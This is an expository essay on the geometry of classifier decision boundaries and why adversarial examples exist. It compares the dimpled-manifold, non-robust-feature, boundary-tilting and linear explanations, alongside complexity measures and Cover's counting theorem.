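The dimple explanation is easiest to follow with two classes, cats and dogs. The attacked network's boundary passes ε below the cats and ε above the dogs. The attack moves every cat down by 2ε and labels it "dog", and moves every dog up by 2ε and labels it "cat". The new network's boundary has to pass above the lowered cats and below the raised dogs. If it also leaves a gap of ε, it will be ε below the cats' original positions and ε above the dogs'. This is the same as the old boundary, so the new network classifies normal cats and dogs correctly.

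A flat sheet at z = 0.5 is a simpler solution, however. It also separates the raised dogs from the lowered cats, with a gap of 2ε to both, but it runs exactly through the normal pictures and gives no useful answer for them. If height had nothing to do with class in normal pictures, a bias towards simple functions would favour this sheet, and the new network should do no better than chance. The network's score of 43.7% suggests that the perturbations contain something that also differs between normal cats and normal dogs.

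Ilyas and colleagues propose this. They define a feature as any function φ that assigns a number to a picture. With y = +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, a feature is useful if the average of y·φ(x) is positive. A useful feature is non-robust if an attacker can make that average negative by changing each picture within the allowed limit. A faint texture that is slightly more common in cat pictures could be such a feature. Training rewards a network for using it, since the only aim is to get the labels right, and an attack can reverse it without visibly changing the picture. In the mislabelled set, the faint patterns match the labels even though the visible shapes don't, and the same patterns are useful on normal pictures.

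Shamir and colleagues regard the two explanations as complementary and associate non-robust features with the off-manifold directions. The definition of a non-robust feature is broad enough to allow this. The function s + (z − 0.5)/ε equals s on the data, so it is just as useful, but a tiny change in height reverses its sign. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, objects that the definition is vacuous because every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart that agrees with it on all the data. The explanations differ on whether the direction of attack carries information about the class in normal pictures. In the cube it carries none, since every normal picture has the same height, whereas the explanation by Ilyas and colleagues requires it to carry some.

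### Variations on the experiment

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, gives a third explanation. The wrong labels are the attacked network's own predictions, so the set contains a good deal of information about that network, and training on it partly copies the network. To show that perturbations aren't necessary, Wallace trained a network for only two passes over the data and kept the 18,768 training pictures it misclassified, using its wrong predictions as labels. A new network trained on these unaltered pictures did well on normal ones. The dimple explanation described above can't account for this result, because nothing moved the pictures up or down.

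Wallace also found the effect with 32 random points in a square. A new network trained only on adversarial examples and their wrong labels classified 23 of the 32 original points correctly. Those points fill the square, so there are no off-manifold directions.

Nakkiran instead changed the attack to find a perturbation that fools one network but not ten others trained separately on the same task. He intended the perturbation to step off the manifold without adding anything typical of the target class. The new attack fooled that network as reliably as before, but a new network trained on the mislabelled examples it produced learned almost nothing about the normal labels.

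| Training set for the new network | Accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 test pictures |
|---|---|
| Ilyas and colleagues: perturbed towards a fixed wrong class | 43.7% |
| Ilyas and colleagues: perturbed towards a random class | 63.3% |
| Wallace: unperturbed, labelled with a network's mistakes | 49.7% |
| Nakkiran: ordinary attack, next class in the list | 33.2% |
| Nakkiran: attack that fools only one network | 2.8% |

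The fixed-class score of 43.7% is more reliable evidence for non-robust features than the random-class score, because some ordinary, visible information evidently got into the random-class perturbations. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, trained a linear classifier on the random-class set using only robust features, and it still reached 23.5% accuracy. The same method gave 6.81%, below chance, on the fixed-class set.

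Nakkiran's result is a problem for the dimple explanation. His perturbations also carry each picture across the attacked network's boundary, which in the cube always means moving up or down, so the new network should have recovered the old boundary just as well. Instead it learned the visible shapes with their shifted labels, and scored 70.8% when Nakkiran tested it on those. Copying alone doesn't explain the difference either, because the labels in both of his training sets are the attacked network's own answers. Ilyas and colleagues reply that perturbations which fool only one network contain no pattern that other networks use, so a new network can't learn anything from them. They never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) builds on the same distinction and calls adversarial examples that don't use such features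 "adversarial bugs".

In another experiment, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that kept, as far as possible, only the features used by a robust network. Training on this set without any attacks produced a network with substantial robustness. This fits the features explanation, but it is harder to see why these pictures would have given the new network deeper dimples.

### Attacks that transfer between networks

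An adversarial example made for one network often fools others, even ones that have a different design or were trained on different images. Shamir and colleagues name this as their main open problem and hope that the common shape of the image manifold will help explain it.

The common shape may not be enough to explain why an attack on one network also works on another. In the cube, only one direction is perpendicular to the data, so any two networks with a nearly horizontal boundary are vulnerable to the same push. CIFAR-10 has about 3,000 off-manifold directions. If each network's steepest off-manifold direction were random, those of two networks would be almost perpendicular, and an attack on one would hardly affect the other.

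Nakkiran's tests also count against treating the slope purely as a leftover of the random start. If it were, networks with independent starting weights would have unrelated off-manifold slopes, and attacks along them would rarely transfer. But an ordinary Euclidean attack on one network succeeded 82.5% of the time on another that differed only in its random start, while his special attack succeeded 1.7% of the time. Random slopes may well explain attacks like his special one, but the ordinary attack must exploit something that both networks learned from the data.

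*Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an online essay, makes a similar point by analogy with software. Programs written separately in haste would all have bugs, but it seems unlikely they would share the same one. Ilyas and colleagues argue that separately trained networks pick up the same non-robust features. To test a consequence of this, they trained five network designs on the fixed-class set and measured how often attacks on the original network fooled normally trained networks of each design. The designs that learned more from the mislabelled pictures were also more vulnerable to the transferred attacks.

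### Near-linearity at the scale of attacks

Melamed and Adi Shamir returned to the local behaviour of f with Yehudai in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (2024), which distinguishes three scales. A network is highly non-linear over large distances, while a ReLU network is exactly linear over tiny distances, as long as no neuron switches on or off. They argue that the network is almost linear at the scale in between, the typical distance from a picture to its nearest adversarial example, meaning that the gradient changes little along the way.

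They prove this for two-layer networks with a smooth activation function, data on a flat subspace, and steps in the off-manifold directions. This is essentially the setting of the 2023 theorem, so the off-manifold weights again keep their random starting values.

They also measured it on networks for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and for ImageNet. They moved each test picture in 100 equal steps up to the usual attack limit and compared the gradient at each step with the gradient at the original picture. The gradient hardly changed in random directions and drifted more in adversarial ones, but in the adversarial examples they plot, the outputs stayed close to a straight-line prediction. The relative drift was about the same for both datasets, although ImageNet pictures have almost 50 times as many pixel values.

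The practical result is a better way to choose which wrong classes to attack. The standard suite of attacks, AutoAttack, targets the nine classes with the highest outputs after the correct one. The new method takes the difference in output between the correct class and each candidate, divides it by the length of the difference in their gradients, and targets the nine classes with the smallest ratios. Each ratio is the first-order distance |f|/‖∇f‖ for that pair of classes. On ImageNet, the method ran about five times faster than AutoAttack. It succeeded on every picture that AutoAttack did and a few more, reducing one network's accuracy under attack from 59.90% to 59.84%.

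Near-linearity fits the formula for the nearly horizontal sheet, in which f is exactly linear in height, but it fits poorly with the idea that adversarial examples sit in narrow spikes, where the gradient should change abruptly on the way in. The measured networks had all been trained to resist attacks, and earlier work links robustness with local linearity, so ordinary networks may be less close to linear. Near-linearity also fits the walls as well as it fits the sheet, because a function that varies slowly along the manifold and not at all perpendicular to it is just as close to linear over a short distance.

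## Whether a boundary that follows every sample is more complex

The usual measures of complexity disagree about whether the sheet is more complex than the walls. A small invented example shows how.

Let the data lie along the line z = 0, with x between 0 and 1, in the middle of a strip where z runs from −0.5 to 0.5. So k = 1, n = 2, and z is the only off-manifold direction. The line consists of ten equal stretches that alternate between cats and dogs. The classifier is

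f(x, z) = sin(10πx) + a·z,

and it answers "cat" where f is positive. On the data z is 0, so f equals sin(10πx) whatever a is. Every value of a therefore gives the same answers on the data, with the same confidence, and a boundary that crosses the data at the same nine places, x = 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9. The number a only sets the slope in the off-manifold direction.

When a = 0, the boundary is nine vertical walls. Once a is greater than 2, the walls have merged into a single sheet along the curve z = −sin(10πx)/a, which passes 1/a below the middle of each cat stretch and 1/a above the middle of each dog stretch.

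| | a = 0 | a = 10 | a = 100 | a = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate pieces of boundary | 9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total length of the boundary | 9 | 2.3 | 1.02 | 1.0002 |
| Sharpest curvature | 0 | 99 | 9.9 | 0.99 |
| Steepest slope of f | 31.4 | 33.0 | 104.8 | 1,000.5 |
| Margin in the middle of a stretch | 0.05 | 0.048 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Crossings of the data | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The sheet is simpler than the walls when complexity is measured by number of pieces or length, but more complex when it is measured by curvature or slope. Raising a beyond 10 makes the sheet flatter and shorter but also brings it closer to the data, so the flattest of the three sheets in the table is also the easiest to attack.

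The walls have zero curvature because the data are one-dimensional. On a two-dimensional manifold, they would have to curve around the clusters. But the sheet's advantage in length grows with the number of stretches. With 1,000 stretches, the walls have a total length of 999, while a sheet with a = 10,000 still has a length of 1.02. The sheet's maximum curvature is then 987, a hundred times its value with ten stretches.

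### Measures of the surface

One can also measure complexity by counting decision regions, the connected sets of inputs that receive the same answer, instead of pieces of boundary. The nine walls divide the strip into ten regions, and the sheet divides it into two. *Understanding Nonlinear Implicit Bias via Region Counts in Input Space* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses this measure. Counting regions in 3,072 dimensions isn't practical, so the paper counts them along a straight segment between two random training pictures. For a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, the average count was 1.13 before training and about 3.3 at the end. Across different training settings, the count had a correlation of 0.98 with the gap between training error and test error.

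That is good evidence that the count is useful, but it hardly tests whether the boundary is made of walls or is a sheet. As Li and colleagues point out, two points can be connected in the full space but disconnected in a slice through it. In the example, any segment between two data points stays on the line z = 0. A segment from the middle of the first stretch to the middle of the last passes through ten regions for every value of a, even though the sheet leaves only two regions in the strip. Segments between real photographs leave the manifold because it is curved, so the counts for walls and a sheet may not be exactly equal there.

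In n dimensions, the equivalent of the boundary's length in the example is its (n−1)-dimensional volume. *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* treats a smaller volume as a sign of a simpler model. By that standard the sheet is simpler, since the other boundary is almost nine times as long. Curvature is harder to reduce to one number. In the strip, it is one divided by the radius of the circle that best fits the bend. The sharpest bend at a = 100 has a radius of about 0.1, so its curvature is about 10. But a boundary in n dimensions has n − 1 principal curvatures at each point, and their average can be tiny even if the boundary bends sharply in a few directions.

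Betti numbers extend the count of a shape's connected pieces to its independent loops that cannot shrink to a point, its enclosed cavities, and so on in higher dimensions. *Topology of deep neural networks* (2020) uses their sum, called the topological complexity. The walls split the cats' region into five separate strips, so its sum is 5, while with the sheet its sum is 1. According to *Topological Expressivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (2023), Bianchini and Scarselli were the first to apply Betti numbers to the decision regions of networks, in 2014, and showed that deep networks can reach exponentially larger sums than networks with one hidden layer. *Data Topology-Dependent Upper Bounds of Neural Network Widths* (2023) gives two shapes with equal Betti numbers to illustrate that these numbers alone cannot determine what network a shape needs.

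A classifier can be fragile even if its regions are not fragmented. Swaminathan and Akgün (2026), in *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, looked for holes in the regions of six ImageNet networks. They joined four pictures of the same predicted class into a loop, then tried to fill the loop with a surface of images that all received the same label. They refined the surface until neighbouring images differed by about half a brightness level per pixel, or until a grid of sample points showed no other label. They could fill all 6,000 loops. On CIFAR-100, they could fill all 2,000 loops in trained networks, compared with 877 of 1,520 in untrained ones. The search could have missed very narrow holes. Either a boundary right beside every photograph, which leaves large unbroken regions on both sides, or boundaries around a few well-connected classes would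 give this result.

### Measures of the function

The steepest slope in the table is the Lipschitz constant of f. This constant alone does not limit the shape of the boundary, because scaling f down reduces the slope without moving the boundary. Béthune, Boissin and colleagues demonstrated this in *Pay attention to your loss* (2021) with networks whose constant could never exceed 1. One network learned 99.96% of random labels for CIFAR-100, and another reproduced the nearly fractal outline of a snowflake.

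The constant L becomes informative when compared with the output on the data. If f changes by at most L per unit of distance, the boundary must be at least |f(x)|/L away from x. The output in the middle of a stretch is 1 or −1 for every a, so this guarantees a margin of 0.032 for the walls and 0.0095 for the sheet with a = 100. The true margins are 0.05 and 0.01. This is the only comparison in which the sheet's disadvantage has a direct practical meaning, but it measures fragility, and a fragile classifier need not have an intricate boundary.

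ReLU networks also have linear regions, parts of the input space where the network is exactly linear. These don't depend on the labels, so they are different from decision regions. Their maximum number grows exponentially with the number of layers, though random weights usually give far fewer. Patel and Montúfar (2024), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, prefer to measure how densely the borders between linear regions are packed near the data, averaged over small random shifts in the network's constant terms. If a zigzag with the same zeros and peaks replaces the sine in the example, it has ten kinks and therefore eleven linear regions. The term a·z is linear and moves none of the kinks, so walls and sheet have the same linear regions and the same density of borders.

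The walls and the sheet also tie when complexity is measured by algebraic degree. *The algebra and the geometry aspect of Deep learning* (2025) attributes overfitting to an excessively complex boundary, and defines a good boundary as one of the lowest degree that classifies a required share of the data correctly. If f is a polynomial, it must change sign nine times along the line z = 0, so its degree is at least 9. A polynomial p(x) of degree 9 is enough for the walls, and p(x) + a·z, also of degree 9, is enough for the sheet.

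The ties all come from the border, the set where the boundary cuts the data manifold, which is the same for the walls and the sheet. The border has dimension k − 1, and in the example it consists of nine points. A figure in the first version of the paper by Shamir and colleagues contrasts an (n−1)-dimensional dimpled sheet with a "simple" (k−1)-dimensional boundary inside the manifold, but the sheet also contains a (k−1)-dimensional border where it cuts the manifold.

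### A flat boundary that fits every sample

As a grows without limit, the sheet approaches the flat line z = 0, which runs through all the data and separates none of it. But a flat boundary can still fit every sample if the samples differ slightly in their off-manifold coordinates.

Suppose the data manifold is a flat subspace through the origin, and shift each of m samples off it by a distance δ, each in its own direction eᵢ perpendicular to the manifold and to all the other shifts. With labels yᵢ of +1 or −1, choose the weights

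w = (y₁e₁ + y₂e₂ + … + yₘeₘ) / δ.

Then w · xᵢ = yᵢ for every sample, whatever the labels are. The boundary w · x = 0 is in one piece, has no curvature and has the lowest possible degree, yet it classifies all m samples correctly. Its distance from each sample is δ/√m. For 3,000 pictures, each shifted by 0.5, this distance is about 0.009.

Real samples aren't so neatly arranged, but Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, counted how many labellings a flat boundary can fit in general. Take m points in n dimensions in general position, which means that every set of n of them is linearly independent. Of the 2ᵐ ways to assign two labels, a flat boundary through the origin can separate exactly

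C(m, n) = 2 × [ (m−1 choose 0) + (m−1 choose 1) + … + (m−1 choose n−1) ].

The proof adds one point at a time, and Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, sets it out in a page. Any labelling that a flat boundary could separate before can still be separated if the new point receives the label of the side it is on. The new point can take either label only if some separating boundary passes exactly through it, since a tiny tilt then puts it on either side. Forcing the boundary through a given point costs one dimension, so there are C(m, n−1) such labellings, and

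C(m+1, n) = C(m, n) + C(m, n−1).

For four points in a plane, the formula gives 8 of the 16 labellings. If there are no more points than dimensions, it gives all of them. At m = 2n it gives exactly half, which for CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions means 6,144 pictures. The change around that number is abrupt. A flat boundary can separate about 97% of all labellings of 6,000 points but only about 2.5% of the labellings of 6,300. Cover concluded that a linear classifier has a capacity of two random patterns per adjustable weight. (An offset that frees the boundary from the origin adds one more weight.)

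General position is essential. If the pictures lay exactly on a flat 20-dimensional subspace through the origin, only the on-manifold part of w would affect w · x, so the other 3,052 dimensions would add nothing and the capacity would be about 40. Likewise, in the striped example, a straight boundary can cross the data only once, but it needs to cross nine times. Each sample must have its own off-manifold component, which can come from noise or from the curvature of the manifold. For instance, the points (t, t², …, tⁿ) form a one-dimensional curve, but any n of them with different non-zero values of t are linearly independent.

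A flat boundary has practically no chance of fitting random labels for all 50,000 training pictures of CIFAR-10, because they far exceed its capacity, but a slightly curved boundary could fit them. Cover's count also applies to any family of surfaces whose equation is linear in its coefficients, with the number of coefficients in place of n. Surfaces of degree 2 in 3,072 dimensions have 4,723,201 coefficients, so a surface of this kind can fit any two-class labelling of 50,000 pictures in general position. If overfitting were defined by degree, fitting random labels would hardly count as overfitting, because it would raise the degree only from 1 to 2.

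Fitting the samples in this way does very little to determine the labels of new inputs. By Cover's formula, for 6,144 points in 3,072 dimensions, the label of a new point remains undetermined in about 98% of the labellings that a flat boundary can separate, because another flat boundary also fits the samples and gives the new point the opposite label. Cover set aside the natural clustering of real categories, which makes real labels much more predictable than random ones. In the construction with separate shifts, a new picture with its own perpendicular shift gets an output of exactly zero.

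### When the data force a complex boundary

In the cases so far, the boundary could be either simple or complicated, but some arrangements of data restrict its shape more. Olah (2014), in *Neural Networks, Manifolds, and Topology*, gives the example of a disc of radius 1/3 surrounded by a ring of the other class, with radii between 2/3 and 1. Any classifier that separates the two classes must have a boundary in the plane that includes a closed loop around the disc.

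A network with only two neurons in each layer cannot classify this set perfectly, however many layers it has. Olah's proof covers layers that multiply by a weight matrix, shift the result and apply a strictly increasing function such as tanh to each coordinate. If the matrix is invertible, the layer deforms the plane without tearing or folding it, so the ring still surrounds the disc and no straight line can separate them. If the matrix isn't invertible, it flattens the plane onto a line or a point, and part of the ring lands on the disc. With a third neuron, the network can compute something like the height x² + y², which puts the disc below 1/9 and the ring above 4/9, so a plane at height 1/4 separates them.

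*Low-dimensional topology of deep neural networks* (Ren and Lim, 2026) extends this to linked classes, such as two interlocked rings in three dimensions. The linking number measures how often one ring winds through the other. One finds it by drawing the rings on paper, giving each crossing between them a value of +1 or −1 according to the directions of the strands, and halving the total. Interlocked rings have a linking number of 1 or −1, and separate rings have 0. The number stays the same as long as the rings move without touching.

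If a flat surface separates two rings, each can shrink to a point on its own side, so their linking number must be 0. To separate the rings, a network that ends in a linear layer must therefore unlink them before that layer. Ren and Lim prove layer by layer that a feedforward network cannot do this if no layer is wider than the input and every activation is monotone, meaning it never switches between rising and falling.

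- An invertible linear map preserves the linking number, except perhaps for its sign.
- A rising activation such as ReLU can act gradually, with every coordinate moving in a straight line from its old value to its new one. It never reverses the order of two values, so points from different rings don't collide on the way. A falling activation adds only a reflection, which may change the sign.
- A linear map that isn't invertible forces linked rings to intersect, and later layers can't separate points that have merged.

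The same reasoning applies to the boundary in the input space, for any kind of classifier. If the region around one ring had no hole, the ring could shrink to a point inside it without touching the other ring, and the linking number would be 0. The region must therefore have a hole, as it does when the boundary is a tube around the ring. Any boundary that separates the rings has this complexity because of how the data are arranged.

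Two linked rings can be separated in four dimensions by lifting one away from the other, and Ren and Lim note that the obstruction no longer applies to networks one neuron wider than the input. A layer with a skip connection, which adds the layer's input to its output, can also unlink the rings without extra width. It can compute |x| as x + 2·ReLU(−x), which folds space along an axis.

The experiments used networks of width 3, trained on thickened interlocked rings from 30 random starts at each depth. Plain ReLU networks never exceeded 92.8% accuracy. Networks with skip connections averaged at least 96.6% at every depth from three to eight layers, and the best run at each depth reached 100%. Part of the difference comes from training rather than topology. The plain networks' average accuracy fell from 84.3% with three layers to 50.3% with twenty, a decline the theorem doesn't explain because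 it rules out only perfect classification. The results for linked spheres in five dimensions were less clear. With 50 linked pairs, the best plain ReLU network reached 80.2% and the best one with skip connections only 80.9%.

Linking probably doesn't prevent classes of photographs from being untangled in pixel space. Two closed manifolds have a linking number only if their dimensions add up to one less than the dimension of the space around them. Two 20-dimensional classes could be linked in 41 dimensions, but not in a pixel space of 3,072. Olah cites a general result that any k-dimensional manifolds can be untangled in 2k + 2 dimensions, which is 42 for these classes. Links could still matter in a network that passes its data through a very narrow layer.

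Ren and Lim looked for links in CIFAR-10 after projecting the pictures to three dimensions. Deer and dogs were linked in 91% of their runs, and frogs and ships in 18%. In eight-layer networks without skip connections, non-monotone activations did 1.2 percentage points better than monotone ones on deer and dogs, but only 0.1 points better on frogs and ships. However, projecting to three dimensions can create links that don't exist in the original 3,072. Ren and Lim call the evidence correlational and make no claim about the full pixel space. In an online discussion of the essay *Deep Learning Is Applied Topology* (2025), Olah wrote that after a decade he had not gained much traction from the topological approach.

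An off-manifold direction can also simplify the topology of the regions when all the data have the same height. If the disc and the ring both lie at z = 0 in a three-dimensional box, the boundary on the smooth-boundary view is a vertical cylinder around the disc, so the ring's region has a hole. On the data-following view, the boundary can be the shallow bowl z = (x² + y² − 1/4)/a, and then neither region has a hole. Both boundaries meet the plane z = 0 in the same circle, so the border on the data is unchanged.

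Olah wrote that a network without enough dimensions to untangle its classes can still reach high accuracy by stretching the tangled parts very thin, which produces extremely steep slopes. He pointed to the adversarial examples of Szegedy and colleagues as a sign that such slopes occur. But pixel space seems to have more than enough dimensions to untangle the classes, so tangling is unlikely to be the main reason for these slopes.

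### What a dimple for every sample costs

The strongest argument that a boundary following every sample is more complex is based on description length, the number of bits in the shortest description that reproduces the classifier.

Suppose someone labels 50,000 pictures "cat" or "dog" by tossing a coin. Anyone who has the pictures and a classifier that fits them all can read off the labels, so the classifier must contain the information in the coin tosses, about 50,000 bits. With ten random classes, the figure is about 166,000 bits. This is true whatever the shape of the boundary. The flat boundary that fits 6,144 random labels has to store all of them in its orientation, or two bits for each of its 3,072 weights. Although it is flat, its description length is much greater than that of a curved boundary with a short formula.

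A more realistic case is a set of 50,000 pictures with two possible labels, in which a random 2,500 are mislabeled. Specifying which ones takes about 14,300 bits, so a classifier that ignores the wrong labels can be that much shorter than one that fits them. It will probably also predict better, since the errors follow no pattern that carries over to new pictures. The smooth-boundary view is right that dimples around such pictures are unnecessary complexity.

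Where labels do follow a pattern, the boundary's complexity isn't proportional to the number of samples or dimples. A thousand samples spread over the ten stretches of the example need only ten dimples, because neighbours of the same class share one. With a thousand stretches, the sheet would have a thousand dimples, but the formula would change only from sin(10πx) to sin(1000πx). In both cases, the slope a is the only extra number needed to describe the sheet rather than the walls.

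Mislabelled pictures also make the walls longer. Suppose that one sample in the middle of a cat stretch has the label "dog". Enclosing it takes two more walls, which adds 2 to the total length of 9. At a = 100, the sheet can rise from 0.01 below the sample to 0.01 above it and come back down, which adds at most 0.04 to its length. Both boundaries need the same extra information about where the mislabelled sample is, but the sheet needs far less extra surface, although it has to bend more sharply.

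## How a smooth, nearly flat boundary can still be fragile

Szegedy and colleagues first suspected that adversarial examples come from an over-complex boundary, with misclassified inputs forming tiny "pockets" throughout the input space. A random test picture would almost never fall into a pocket, but every picture would have one close by, much as every real number has rational numbers arbitrarily close to it. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, illustrate this with a classifier that tells positive numbers from negative ones and is right for irrational numbers but wrong for rational ones. A number picked at random is irrational with probability 1, so the classifier is almost perfect, yet every number has misclassified numbers arbitrarily close to it. Tanay and Griffin object that the comparison doesn't explain why training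 would produce such a strange rule.

A classifier can be easy to fool even if its boundary has no pockets. In Szegedy and colleagues' experiments on handwritten digits, the least constrained linear classifier was about as easy to fool as a network with two hidden layers, although a linear classifier's boundary between any two classes is flat. Pockets had seemed plausible because random noise rarely fools a network. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but a classifier still got 51% of them right. Perturbations of about 0.06 per pixel designed to fool the classifier reduced its accuracy to zero.

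A flat boundary also explains why random noise fails. Suppose it lies at distance d from a picture, and someone adds noise drawn evenly from a ball of radius r. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, prove that the chance of crossing the boundary is at most

½ (1 − d²/r²)^(n/2).

For n = 3,072 and noise with five times the radius needed, that is about 3 × 10⁻²⁸. Nearly every random direction is almost perpendicular to the shortest path, so even a long random step makes little progress towards the boundary.

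Sutton and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 networks that each separated two classes. Gradient attacks fooled the networks on about 90% of the test pictures. The researchers then tried 2,000 random perturbations on each of those pictures. When the perturbations were up to five times as long as the successful attack, only 2.6% of the pictures changed class at least once. When they were up to ten times as long, 41% did. If the boundary were flat and as far away as the attack suggested, only about 0.02% would have changed, so either the attacks missed a shorter perturbation that changes the class or the real boundary bends towards the picture somewhere else.

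### The linear account

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, reversed the first guess and argued that networks are fragile because they are too linear. Take a linear classifier with output w · x, and let an attacker change each of the n input numbers by at most ε. A perturbation r changes the output by

w · r = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ.

Each term can be at most ε|wᵢ|, which the attacker achieves by setting rᵢ to +ε where the weight is positive and to −ε where it is negative. The largest possible change is therefore

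ε (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|).

If a linear classifier has one weight for each of n pixels, and the weights have an average absolute value of m, then changing every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the output raises it by εmn. The effect on the output grows with n, even though the limit on each pixel's change stays the same.

For CIFAR-10, let every weight be +0.01 or −0.01 and let ε be 8/255. The attack then changes the output by 0.0314 × 0.01 × 3,072, or about 0.96. If the output was 0.5, the picture changes class, even though no pixel value has moved by more than about 3% of its range. A perturbation of the same size with random signs typically changes the output by only 0.017, because most of its terms cancel.

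Goodfellow and colleagues applied the same idea to networks, using the signs of the gradient instead of those of the weights. One such step, with ε = 0.25, raised the error on handwritten digits to 99.9% for a linear classifier and 89.4% for a network. When they increased ε, a network's outputs changed almost linearly, and the wrong answer persisted over a wide range of ε.

Networks are not exactly linear over these distances. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) finds every point along a given line where a network passes from one linear piece to the next. It finds more of these points in the attack direction than in random directions, and concludes that this falsifies the linear account. But the attack only requires the network to be nearly linear, which is possible even with many slight bends.

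### Why the direction of the weights matters

Tanay and Griffin objected instead that the output w · x grows with n, just as the attack's effect on it does. If both grow at the same rate, the attacker gains nothing from extra dimensions. They enlarged pictures of the digits 3 and 7 from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, added a little noise, and trained a linear classifier at each size. Fooling the classifier on 99% of the test digits took a typical change of about 0.16 per pixel at both sizes.

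Whether the objection works depends on how well the weights line up with the pictures. In the CIFAR-10 example, suppose that each number in a picture differs from mid-grey by 0.25, and that a mid-grey picture gives an output of zero. If every difference has the same sign as its weight, the output is about 7.7, and an attack that changes it by 0.96 is too small to reverse its sign. If the signs are unrelated, the output is typically only about 0.14 in size, and the same attack can easily reverse it. The output grows with n when the signs match, but only with √n when they are unrelated.

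When a network's weights are random, its boundary is unrelated to the data. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, proved that many deep networks with random weights behave much like a random linear function.

1. For any given input, the output is unlikely to be large and the gradient is unlikely to be small.
2. The gradient hardly changes within a fairly large ball around the input. In a ReLU network it changes only when neurons switch on or off, and few neurons are close enough to their switching point for a small step to matter.
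3. A short step along the gradient, or against it, therefore changes the sign of the output, as it would for a linear function.

The step is about c/√n times as long as the input, where c depends on the number of layers. For CIFAR-10, 1/√n is 1.8%. DeepFool needed an average change of 2.3% on a trained network, which is of the same order, but the value of c isn't known precisely, so the agreement is at most suggestive. The proof also requires a fixed number of layers. If the depth grows fast enough with n, a random network's output is almost constant and adversarial examples disappear. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether training preserves the nearly linear behaviour.

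Linearity alone doesn't make a classifier fragile, as Tanay and Griffin show with two artificial classes of pictures. The left half of every picture is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier trained on 5,000 pictures of each class learned to ignore the left half and add up the pixel values in the right half. To reach its boundary, an attacker has to turn the whole right half grey, which anyone would notice.

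### Boundary tilting

Tanay and Griffin therefore proposed that adversarial examples arise when the boundary tilts towards the data. In the cube used earlier, suppose the cats occupy one half of the horizontal sheet and the dogs the other, with a vertical wall between them. If the wall tilts about the line where it meets the sheet, it still separates them, even when it is almost horizontal and nearly touches every picture. As in the dimpled manifold model, published five years later, the boundary follows the data, but it has no dimples.

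They measure the tilt from the boundary that lies exactly halfway between the average pictures of the two classes. If a tilted boundary still passes through the midpoint, its distance from each average picture is

half the distance between the averages × cos(tilt angle).

The cosine of the tilt angle is 0.99 at 9°, 0.16 at 81° and 0.017 at 89°. Tilting the boundary in a direction in which the data do not vary changes no answers, and if the data vary a little in that direction, a few answers change. For normally distributed data with a thousandth of the usual spread in the tilting direction, increasing the tilt from 9° to 81° changes 0.2% of the answers but reduces the distance to the boundary to less than a sixth of what it was.

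Tanay and Griffin think training tilts the boundary to fit awkward examples. To test this, they replaced 5% of the pictures in their black-and-white problem with pure noise but kept their labels. They then trained support vector machines, which look for the flat boundary with the widest gap between the classes and can be more or less strict about errors. A tolerant version misclassified 2.2% of the training pictures, and its boundary tilted by 3°. A strict version fitted every picture, but its boundary tilted by 87°, and a barely visible, noise-like perturbation could then fool it.

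If the weights on the right half add up to zero, they have no effect on the clean pictures, because the right halves of those pictures are uniform. The 500 noise pictures vary there, so the classifier can use those weights to give each one its required label. The resulting flat boundary fits every sample by its off-manifold component, but it lies close to all of them.

### Whether regularisation removes the tilt

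Regularisation discourages a classifier from fitting the training data too closely, usually by penalising large weights. Tanay and Griffin varied its strength on the digits 3 and 7 and found a tilt of about 4° with the most regularisation and 83° with the least. The test error was lowest at an intermediate strength. They conclude that a proper level of regularisation avoids the strongest adversarial examples, which come from overfitting.

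Even for flat boundaries, penalizing large weights reduces the tilt only if the penalty applies to the original pixel values. When Tanay and Griffin first rescaled the data so that every principal direction had equal variance, a common preparation step, the tilt rose to almost exactly 90°. The rescaling had magnified directions with hardly any variance, so the classifier could use them without large weights. With the penalty that gave the best performance, the classifier made only 1.5% errors on test digits, but adversarial examples existed at a distance of around 10⁻¹⁸.

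Regularisation can also reduce accuracy before it makes a classifier much harder to fool. Szegedy and colleagues increased the weight penalty by a factor of 10,000 on a linear classifier for all ten digits. The average change needed to fool it rose from 0.062 to 0.14 per pixel, but its test error rose from 7.4% to 20%.

Tanay and Griffin suspected that deep networks suffer from a non-linear form of tilting, but they did not know how to regularise these networks effectively or whether it was possible. Later experiments by Melamed and colleagues support them in one respect, since a weight penalty moved the boundary away from points on a line and a plane. Those experiments are far from showing that the penalty would work for photographs, which a network rescales many times on the way to its output.

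### Small error rates on high-dimensional spheres

Overfitting isn't necessary for fragility either. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018), first titled *Adversarial Spheres*, studied two classes of points, each spread evenly over its own sphere. The spheres have the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3, so any sphere with that centre and a radius in between separates the classes perfectly.

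"Adversarial Spheres" reports an experiment in 500 dimensions in which a network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million fresh points, made no errors on 20 million test points. A search for errors then stayed on the inner sphere, so every point tried still belonged to the inner class. The errors it found were on average only 0.18 from the starting point. Among 10,000 random points on that sphere, the closest two were 1.25 apart.

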